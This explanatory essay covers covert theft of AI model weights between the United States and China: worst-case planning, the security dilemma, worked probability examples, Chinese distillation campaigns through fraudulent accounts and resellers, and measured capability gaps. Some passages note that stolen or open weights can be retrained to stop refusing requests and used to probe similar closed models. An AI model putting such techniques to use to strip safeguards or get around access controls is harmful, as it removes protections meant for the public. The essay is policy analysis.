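# Covert Theft of AI Models and Worst-Case Planning Between Rival States

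## What stolen model weights are and why uncertainty about them matters

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of them, and together they hold almost everything the model has learned. They are stored as files, and anyone with those files and enough computers can run the model. Covert theft of AI models means that a state, or someone acting on its behalf, secretly copies these files from a company in a rival state. The discussion mostly concerns the United States and China, because American companies lead in AI and American officials have for years accused China of stealing technology.

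A government can discover that missiles have been stolen by counting those that remain. Theft of model weights is harder to detect because the thief copies them, so the company still has its weights, its service runs as before, and it may never find out. Its government must then judge how strong a rival is without knowing whether the rival already holds the company's best model. If it guesses too low, the rival's capabilities will surprise it, and if it guesses too high, it may arm against a rival that took nothing, or even attack it. Governments have made both mistakes with older weapons. The first Soviet atomic test came in 1949, sooner than American analysts expected, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons stocks that Iraq no longer had.

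### What a thief gains

Most of the cost of an advanced model comes before anyone uses it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a finished model at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. These prices date from early 2024, but they show why RAND treats the weights as the main prize for a thief, who would pay to run the model but not to train it.

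A thief also escapes the developer's control. A company that rents out access to its model can refuse dangerous requests, watch what customers do and cut them off. It can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's machines. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, compares stolen weights with "open-weight" models, which anyone may download. Users can retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing requests, and nobody can recall it. Stolen weights would carry the same risks, but the model would be more capable and the thief would have no reputation, licence or customers to protect. The report adds that people who hold one model's weights may be able to find flaws in similar closed models. If a rival state's ministries or armed forces rely on the stolen model, or on a close relative of it, the thief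 can rehearse attacks on it in private.

The value of stolen weights depends on what the thief could have obtained without stealing them. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than one year ahead of the best open-weight ones. The useful measure is the lag, the number of months by which a rival's best model trails one's own. Stealing a model that is already on sale shortens the lag by some months at most, because the rival could soon have downloaded or built something similar.

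Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* describes a hypothetical OpenAI model that the company uses only internally and that makes its AI research five times faster. A state that stole the model could use it to speed up its own research by the same factor. It would then keep gaining on its rival each month, whereas stealing an ordinary model would give it a one-time gain. Banerjee's post is informal and quickly written, but the reasoning holds, and it explains why the term "frontier model" has to cover any model at or near the highest existing capability, released or not. Unreleased models also make planning harder, because a government may not know exactly what its own companies have in their laboratories, and so may not know what there was to steal.

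### What a thief still lacks

A thief needs computers to run stolen weights. One copy answering one question at a time needs little hardware, but a state that wants the model to run a national surveillance system, or to do the work of ten thousand researchers, needs a great many advanced chips. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. A thief with a tenth of the victim's chips, and equal skill in using them, gets about a tenth of the victim's output from the same model. That is enough for some purposes, such as finding one serious flaw in a widely used program, which may take little computing power and do great damage. A planner therefore has to estimate the rival's chips as well as the chance of theft. The chips are much easier to estimate, since data centres are large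 buildings that draw a lot of power.

The thief also needs the architecture, the structure that a model has before training begins, but this is a weak barrier. RAND notes that the architecture is harder to guard than the weights because it is a small piece of information that many employees must know, and that an expert might work it out from the weights.

Know-how is harder to get from the files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. As a measure of their value, it cites a finding that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, a developer whose methods are two years old needs eight times as much computing power for the same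 result. A thief with only the weights can therefore run today's model but will struggle to build its successor at the victim's cost.

Banerjee thinks that weights reveal the architecture and little else, unless the company trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case the thief could try asking the model about them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow that weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them. The more serious uncertainty is what else was stolen. Banerjee points out that an attacker good enough to take the weights has probably taken many of the company's research secrets too. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that getting insights through people, by recruiting an employee or just listening to a careless one, was highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill. A planner who suspects that the weights were stolen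 therefore has little reason to assume that the company's know-how is still secret.

Finally, a stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft while the victim keeps training. A copy that starts one month behind will be two months behind a month later, unless the thief improves it or steals the next version. Stealing again requires continued access, and a company that discovers a break-in will tighten its security. The thief therefore has a strong motive, apart from diplomacy, to keep the theft secret.

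### The public record on theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025. They noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recalled. The count is based on press stories about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both models leaked onto the open internet, where the developers and everyone else could see what had happened, so we can learn little from them about a state that takes a model and keeps quiet.

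Reports from 2026 add warnings and signs of weak security, but no confirmed theft of frontier weights by a state. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* described a break-in at OpenAI by researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India. If three people could get in, a large intelligence service presumably could too.

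Around the start of October, Congressman Ro Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI to ask for everything they knew about attempts by hostile actors to obtain their weights. CFi.CN's *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026), a short item about the letter on a Chinese financial news site, describes direct theft of complete weights as "relatively rare". The phrase leaves open the possibility that such theft has happened, but it is too loose to count as evidence, and the item names no case. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is far better documented, notably in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), but it copies some abilities without taking the weights.

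RAND grades the protection of model weights on a five-level scale. The most direct evidence on how hard a theft would be appeared on 4 December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters text, relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic and OpenAI are at or just below level 3. The *Financial Times* cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the claim. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that level 3 is enough to stop criminal gangs, while levels 4 and 5 are for state-backed attackers.

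Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the exact grade, but it does less to rebut the main point, because Anthropic itself had said in August, according to Faisal, that state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws were "out of scope" for its safeguards. The company added that no other frontier developer could stop them either.

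More than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts ranked possible projects for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first in importance. Three of the paper's contributors disclose that they work for a company that sells security services to AI laboratories. The ranking is evidence that well-informed people are worried, but not that a theft has occurred.

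A capable state could probably steal frontier weights, but nobody has publicly shown that one has. The lack of public cases is weaker evidence against theft than it seems, because a company with customers and investors has reasons to hide the loss of its most valuable asset, a government may keep a known theft secret, and some thefts may go unnoticed. The probability that a state has stolen weights is therefore above zero but hard to estimate.

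### Estimates, worst cases and the security dilemma

Governments express this kind of uncertainty in intelligence estimates, which are formal judgements of a rival's capabilities or intentions, ideally with a statement of how confident the analysts are. American agencies share a standard for the wording, Intelligence Community Directive 203, under which "almost no chance" means a probability of 1 to 5%, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20% and "unlikely" means 20 to 45%. Analysts rate their confidence separately, based on how good the evidence is. An agency might well write that theft of model weights is unlikely and that it has low confidence in this judgement.

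A defence planner who reads that sentence still has to decide what to prepare for. Worst-case planning means preparing for the strongest rival the evidence allows instead of the most likely one. The argument for it is sound. If a country assumes that its rival trails by eight months and the true figure is one, it may face cyberattacks or weapons that it has no time to answer. If it overestimates its rival, it wastes money, which most people would consider the better mistake.

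The problem with this argument is that the rival is watching, so the waste is not only money. The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950, and Robert Jervis gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma exists when steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. The other state responds, the first sees the response as a threat, and both can end up worse off although neither wanted a conflict.

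Jervis held that how bad this gets depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether a state can tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. He thought the worst case was when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of preparation look alike. Advanced AI makes them hard to tell apart. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair will find the same flaws for an attacker, and a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is used for attack or defence.

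Suspicion of theft can start the spiral even if nothing was stolen. Suppose Washington wrongly suspects that Beijing has stolen the weights of the best American model. Washington then spends heavily on military AI and closes off its laboratories. Officials in Beijing know they took nothing, so the build-up looks to them like a bid for dominance, and they expand both their own programme and their spying. American agencies notice the spying and take it as confirmation of the theft. Beijing cannot easily prove its innocence. A state accused of hiding missiles can open its bases to inspectors, but to show that it has no copy of a set of files, it would have to let them search every computer it owns.

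### Four states of knowledge

What the two governments do after a theft depends on who knows about it, and on who knows that the other knows.

If a theft goes undetected, the victim keeps planning as if its rival were still as far behind as before. Relations stay calm because of this false estimate. The thief benefits only while the theft stays secret, which limits what it can do with the model. Banerjee observes that publishing the model or selling access to it would hurt the thief diplomatically, since the developer could recognise its own work, for instance by using a secret phrase that it had trained the model to react to. Using the model quietly inside a weapons laboratory or an intelligence service carries much less risk. The danger of undetected theft is that the victim could be surprised in a crisis because it still believes it has an advantage that it has already lost.

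Suspected theft covers cases in which the victim thinks a theft is possible or likely but cannot confirm it. The victim behaves the same way whether or not a theft took place. An innocent rival therefore faces the same build-up as a guilty one without gaining the weights, which gives it one less reason not to steal them.

A victim may also detect the theft without the thief knowing. The victim then has an accurate estimate, can watch what the thief does, and might leave doctored files for the thief to take next time. But it can't use the knowledge openly without revealing how it found out. If it starts to arm, it can't explain why, and the thief, who still believes that nobody noticed, is likely to mistake its motive for plain hostility.

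Theft is open when both sides know of it and each knows that the other knows, whether through admission, exposure or proof. The victim no longer doubts that its rival has the model, but is still unsure about the rival's chips and plans, as it would be with any weapon. The two governments can threaten, retaliate or bargain over a fact that neither disputes. However, the victim's public now knows too, and may demand a response that its leaders would rather avoid.

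A country that fails to detect a theft sees no sign of one, just as a country with perfectly safe laboratories would. A careful government that has noticed nothing must therefore still put some probability on theft, and a small probability can have a large effect on its plans.

### An illustrative example

The numbers here are invented and serve only to show how that happens. Suppose that, if no theft has taken place, the rival's lag follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 8 months and a standard deviation of 2. If there has been a theft, the lag is 1 month. Call the probability of theft p. The chance that the true lag is x months or less, for any x of at least 1, is then

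p + (1 − p) × Φ((x − 8) / 2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The planner does not prepare for every conceivable rival. He prepares for the shortest lag that has at least a 5% chance of being met or undercut.

If theft is impossible, the planner needs the point below which 5% of the bell curve lies, which is 1.645 standard deviations under the mean, or about 4.7 months. If the probability of theft is 3%, the theft case supplies 3 of the 5 percentage points he needs, so only 2 have to come from the bell curve. That point is further out in the tail, and the planning lag drops to about 3.9 months. The lag is 3.4 months at 4% and about 1.8 months at 4.9%. At 5%, the theft case supplies all 5 points and the planning lag is 1 month. It stays at 1 month for any higher probability of theft, even 90%.

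The average lag, 8 − 7p months, hardly changes in the meantime. Each extra percentage point of theft probability shortens it by 0.07 months, or about two days, whereas going from 4% to 5% shortens the planning lag by almost two and a half months. This is because the average weights every possibility by its probability, while the planner ignores a possibility until it reaches the cut-off and then treats it as the case to prepare for.

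| Probability of theft | Average lag (months) | Planning lag, 1% cut-off | Planning lag, 5% cut-off | Planning lag, 10% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| 3% | 7.8 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 5% | 7.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| 7% | 7.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The example exaggerates how suddenly the planning lag falls, because it assumes that the planner knows exactly what a theft would give the rival. The limits on chips and know-how make that doubtful. If a theft were equally likely to leave the rival anywhere from 1 to 5 months behind, the planning lag would fall more gradually, to about 3.7 months at a theft probability of 5% and 2.8 months at 10%. It would still fall much faster than the average lag. A planner could also drop the cut-off and weight the consequences of each possible mistake by its probability, which would make his response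 smoother. But a government usually has to name the threat it is sizing a force or budget for, which brings back something like a cut-off.

The absence of a reported theft gives a planner only limited reassurance. Suppose a planner starts with a 10% probability of theft and believes that the company would notice half of all thefts. If the company detects nothing, the probability falls to 5.3%, and he continues to prepare for a lag of 1 month. If he believed that the company would notice 60% of thefts, the probability would fall to 4.3% and the planning lag would go back up to 3.2 months. His assessment of the rival therefore depends on how well he thinks the company can detect theft. If the leading laboratories lack protection against state attackers, a detection rate of 20% may be more realistic, which would leave the probability at about 8% when no theft is detected.

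Two planners can agree on all of this and still disagree about the rival. If both put the probability of theft at 7%, a planner with a 5% cut-off prepares for a rival 1 month behind and asks for emergency funds, while a planner with a 10% cut-off prepares for a rival 4.3 months behind and sees no emergency. They will probably argue about the evidence and suspect each other of misreading it, although they actually disagree about how much risk to accept. Better intelligence would settle the disagreement only if it moved the probability above 10% or well below 5%.

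The wording of the estimate can make matters worse. Under the American standard, 5% is the border between "almost no chance" and "very unlikely". Both phrases sound reassuring, so a minister might not notice if an agency switched from one to the other. For a planner with a 5% cut-off, that change could mean planning for a rival who is 1 month behind instead of 3 or 4.

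## Chinese labs and copied American models, 2025–2026

### The surprise of January 2025

American officials had to revise an estimate of this kind in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 seemed to match OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million, and anyone could download its weights. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), many people called the release a Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that surprised Americans in 1957.

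DeepSeek's low costs set off most of the debate. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China because it believes that building frontier AI requires large numbers of them. If DeepSeek had found a far cheaper method, the restrictions would achieve little, and American analysts would have to raise their estimates of China's future strength.

David Sacks, the White House official for AI and cryptocurrency, offered another explanation, saying there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Microsoft's security researchers had already noticed in 2024 that people with suspected links to DeepSeek were pulling large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, the paid interface that other companies' software uses to send questions to a model and get answers.

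An API customer receives only answers, because the weights stay on OpenAI's computers. The main American accusations of 2025 and 2026 all concerned distillation, and none alleged that a Chinese lab had taken weights.

Undeclared chips may also have helped. A senior American official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest. Forecasts depend heavily on which explanation is right. Engineers with better methods could overtake the Americans, while those who mostly copy will struggle to surpass the models they copied. A company with undeclared chips could also run a stolen model on a larger scale than American planners assumed.

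### The disclosures of February 2026

Anthropic published the first detailed numbers a year later in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, whose model had caused the alarm, accounted for about 1% of the total. These figures include only the exchanges that Anthropic detected, so they don't show how much DeepSeek may have taken from other companies.

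Many of the questions were designed to produce good training material. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which gives a student model a method to imitate as well as a result. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. Such grades are useful in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from their scores.

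Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic said it had identified the labs "with high confidence" from internet addresses, payment patterns and other data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic published no logs that would let outsiders check this.

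OpenAI made a similar complaint that month to the House Select Committee on China. It said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers automatically and had got around its access restrictions. Google's threat intelligence group reported that attempts to copy its Gemini models had increased over the previous year.

Anthropic also argued that observers had wrongly taken the fast progress of these laboratories as a sign that export controls were failing, when the progress depended "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic has long supported export controls and competes with all three laboratories, so it had an interest in this conclusion. The counts of accounts and exchanges don't establish how much the progress depended on American models. Just Security, which wants sanctions on the laboratories, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given campaign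 improved a model.

### From the White House memo to Kimi K3

The White House took up the accusation on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, sent a memo to the heads of federal agencies. He wrote that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. Asia Times quotes him as saying they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the accusation could complicate President Trump's coming visit to Beijing. The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill to list and sanction those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale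 campaigns* reports that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

The language of theft made it easy to misunderstand what Kratsios had alleged. The House bill is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) told readers that foreigners were breaking into American networks to extract frontier models, which sounds like theft of weights. Yet the same article relays Kratsios's point that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals. That is true of distilled models, whereas a model run from stolen weights would have the same capabilities as the original. A planner who confuses the two will overestimate the probability that weights have been stolen.

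In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the White House plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. Soon after, in June, Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used some 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what users see, in tests by the evaluation company Arena. Until then, policymakers had been reassured by estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. For the second time in 18 months, a Chinese model had exceeded American estimates, and American officials again attributed its performance to copying. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's flagship. Moonshot denied it and credited its own innovations.

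The dates limit how much Fable 5 can have contributed to K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, so Moonshot had less than seven weeks to collect its answers, train on them and launch K3. That is enough time to improve a nearly finished model, but probably too little to build a model of K3's size around those answers. Older American models could have contributed more.

American companies disagreed about how serious this was. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) describes a letter of 24 July from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. The signatories argued that distillation is an everyday technique and that the government should deal with unlawful copying through narrow legal and commercial rules. Nvidia sells chips and Meta gives models away, so these companies had their own interests in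 the dispute, as did Anthropic and OpenAI on the other side.

### The military papers

*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters investigation of 31 July, covers how the Chinese armed forces use the outputs of American AI models. It reports on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, most of which Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had analysed. The full text, carried by MyJoyOnline, gives several examples. Researchers in Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, wanted help with sensitive source code but couldn't trust a foreign model with classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries to run inside military networks. Researchers at the North University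 of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for a system that monitors social media.

These papers show that military researchers want American capabilities and will use American outputs to get them. They are poor evidence of access to frontier models, because GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model of its generation. Some of the other papers describe distillation in its ordinary engineering sense. For example, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, which need not have involved an American model.

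Unit 96941's researchers probably didn't have the weights of a strong American model when they did this work, because they could have run it on their own network instead of using GPT-3.5's summaries. But the papers can't show whether others in the military had stolen weights. A military that had them would restrict them to a few people and forbid publication, so open papers would come from researchers without access.

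Distillation by companies can benefit the armed forces more directly. Just Security cites Jamestown's finding of dozens of PLA procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models. If DeepSeek improved those models with outputs from American models, the PLA benefits without running its own distillation campaign.

In one of the papers, from January 2026, researchers at China's Army Engineering University warned that an adversary might reconstruct a model's abilities from its public outputs, and proposed ways to mask what the outputs reveal. The Chinese military evidently believes its own models are worth copying too.

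### The September advisory and the Chinese replies

On 8 September three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, said in joint advisory AA26-251A that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies' central judgement that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

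The published evidence supports the fact of copying better than it supports that judgement. Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens, so billions can only be a small share, though even a small share may matter a great deal late in training, when a model learns to reason and use tools. The list of copied models also doesn't fit R1's release date. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies tied DeepSeek's campaign to R1 and its sister model V3, and listed GPT-5 among the targets. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, and the list may refer to the later versions, but in that case it is weak evidence of how DeepSeek built the original R1.

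The agencies also said the figure that had caused the alarm, $5.6 million for V3, was misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek had extracted. SecureWorld points out that they relied on DeepSeek's own technical report here and offered no independent accounting. It also notes that they presented the Chinese government's role as an inference, with the phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness", and had no direct evidence that Beijing had ordered anything.

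As one countermeasure, the agencies advised companies to give suspected copiers slightly worse answers without telling them. A Chinese laboratory that trains on these answers can't be sure what its model has learned, and American analysts don't know exactly how much the answers have damaged it. The advice is public, so Chinese laboratories now know to check for worse answers.

Beijing replied within a day. The foreign ministry spoke of unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry gave a longer answer (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). Its spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique used around the world, said that some American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused Washington of trying to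 keep a monopoly on computing power. The spokesperson also noted that the two heads of state had agreed to hold talks on AI, and warned that China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

The ministry has a point about the technique, since American developers routinely distil their own models. But it did not address the fake accounts, which are the stronger part of the American case. It describes sanctions on these laboratories as an attack on China's development, while American officials call them a defence of American property.

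### A weaker rival or a stronger one

An American analyst who accepts every word of the advisory could draw two opposite conclusions from it.

A planner might conclude that China is weaker than its models suggest, because a laboratory that learns from American models' answers will struggle if it loses access to those models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) takes this view in a report of 20 November, which finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A planner who accepts this would expect the lag to grow once the companies close the fake accounts. A week after the report, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might lag by up to nine months, and listed the crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

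Or she might conclude that the Chinese state can run stronger models than Chinese laboratories publish. If Chinese companies will break rules on this scale to get answers from American models, Chinese intelligence officers, who routinely break into foreign networks, presumably want the models' weights. The leading American companies are poorly protected against states, so those officers may already have the weights.

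The campaigns themselves count against the second conclusion. A laboratory that already had Claude's weights could query its own copy as often as it liked, without resellers or any risk of detection. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax would have had little reason to hurry if it already had Anthropic's unreleased models.

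Suppose, using invented numbers, that she starts with a 10% probability that MiniMax holds stolen Claude weights. She thinks MiniMax would be 60% likely to run such a campaign if it had no weights, and only 20% likely, perhaps as cover, if it had them. After seeing the campaign, she should lower her probability that MiniMax has the weights to about 3.6%.

That result applies to the company, but the campaigns are weak evidence for or against theft by the Chinese state as a whole. An intelligence service that had stolen Claude might never tell MiniMax, because every extra person who knows about a theft can expose it, and MiniMax would then keep buying answers through resellers. CyberScoop's summary of the advisory, that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but doesn't direct it, also suggests that the companies act on their own.

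The two conclusions call for different policies, though both camps in Washington can cite the same advisory. If China is weaker than it looks, the United States can close the accounts and wait. If China may hold stolen weights, waiting is dangerous, and the case for emergency spending on security and military AI is much stronger.

### The measured gap

The main official measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found that it trailed the American frontier by about eight months.

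CAISI borrows its method from educational testing. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks and converts the abilities to a point scale, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as good, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. To get the lag, CAISI asks when an American model first reached V4's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which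 was about eight months old.

V4 matched GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in DeepSeek's own tests, which suggested a lag of about two months. DeepSeek's tests and CAISI's differ mainly in difficulty and secrecy. On one mathematics contest in CAISI's set, V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen, and because CAISI says it chose its tests before it knew the results. But a different choice of tests would give a different lag.

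CAISI's later work shows a smaller gap. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which came out in June, was about as capable overall as a model OpenAI released six months earlier, and that it trailed by four months in cyber skills.

| Chinese model | Basis of comparison | American models at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's own choice of tests | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | about 2 months |
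| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, cyber skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |

Kimi K3 divided opinion further. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only the two newest American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said that China had caught up. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, found K3 behind the best American models in cyber skills. In 41 tasks on flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its own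 choosing on the target, the most serious result an attacker can achieve. The best American models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak cyber results, since a student model learns only the abilities its teacher displayed. This would support the view of China as a weaker rival, but other test results count against it. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the same tests, and CAISI had put GLM-5.2 only four months behind the frontier in cyber skills. K3 seems about as far behind as other recent Chinese models, with no unusual weakness for distillation to explain.

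Averages over longer periods fall in the middle of these figures. Just Security gives a mean lag of about seven months since 2023, which matches a figure from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. UK AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Chinese state media prefer percentages, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to about 3%, the lowest on record. Such a percentage means little unless readers know which test produced it. In CAISI's results, V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 3 points on another mathematics contest and by 33 points on a test of abstract reasoning.

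### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these figures describe models that their developers chose to release. CAISI gets its Chinese models from Hugging Face, a public website where developers post weights for anyone to download. It has better access to American models, and tested several with some safeguards switched off. A stronger model kept inside DeepSeek, or a stolen one run by a Chinese ministry, would not appear on Hugging Face. American planners can therefore use the measured lag to estimate the minimum that China can do, but not the maximum.

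Public official estimates don't establish how good China's best model is. In their 2025 annual threat assessment, the American intelligence agencies judged that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030, but that is a judgement about intentions, not capabilities. CAISI's official duties include assessing the AI capabilities of adversaries, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it, but its published evaluations cover released models. The House committee's November report has a classified annex, which may contain more.

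Chinese analysts have the same problem with American models. They know the released ones well, partly because Chinese laboratories have put millions of questions to them, but they can't examine the models that OpenAI or Anthropic use only in-house. There is reason to expect those models to be powerful, since a Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites gave the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%. The 3% gap cited by China Daily can't reassure a careful planner in Beijing, because it compares only products on the market.

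A simple formula shows what this does to both sides. Suppose that the best released Chinese model is m months behind the best released American one. American companies hold their new models back for u months before release, and Chinese companies hold theirs back for c months. The lag between the best models that each side really has is then

m + u − c

If m is CAISI's 8 months and both countries hold models back for 3 months, the true lag is also 8 months. An American planner who knows the American delay, but thinks the Chinese delay could be as long as 6 months, prepares for a rival only 5 months behind. A Chinese planner who knows the Chinese delay, but thinks the American delay could be as long as 6 months, prepares for a rival 11 months ahead. Each overestimates the other side by 3 months, although both have read the public evidence correctly.

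The formula does not hold after a theft. If China copied the best unreleased American model s months ago, the true lag is at most s months, whatever the values of m and c. A theft last month would leave China at most one month behind, while CAISI would still measure a lag of six or eight months. China would probably keep the stolen model secret, because releasing it would let others use fingerprinting to test whether it derives from the American one.

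## Pangu and Qwen: how to tell whether a model was copied

In July 2025 a little-known group used fingerprinting evidence to accuse Huawei of building one of its Pangu models from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Both companies are Chinese, and nobody alleged espionage. Both had published their weights, so anyone could download the two models and compare them. Those conditions are about as easy as they get for a test of copying, but whether Huawei had copied Alibaba's model was still unresolved a year later.

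### The accusation and the denial

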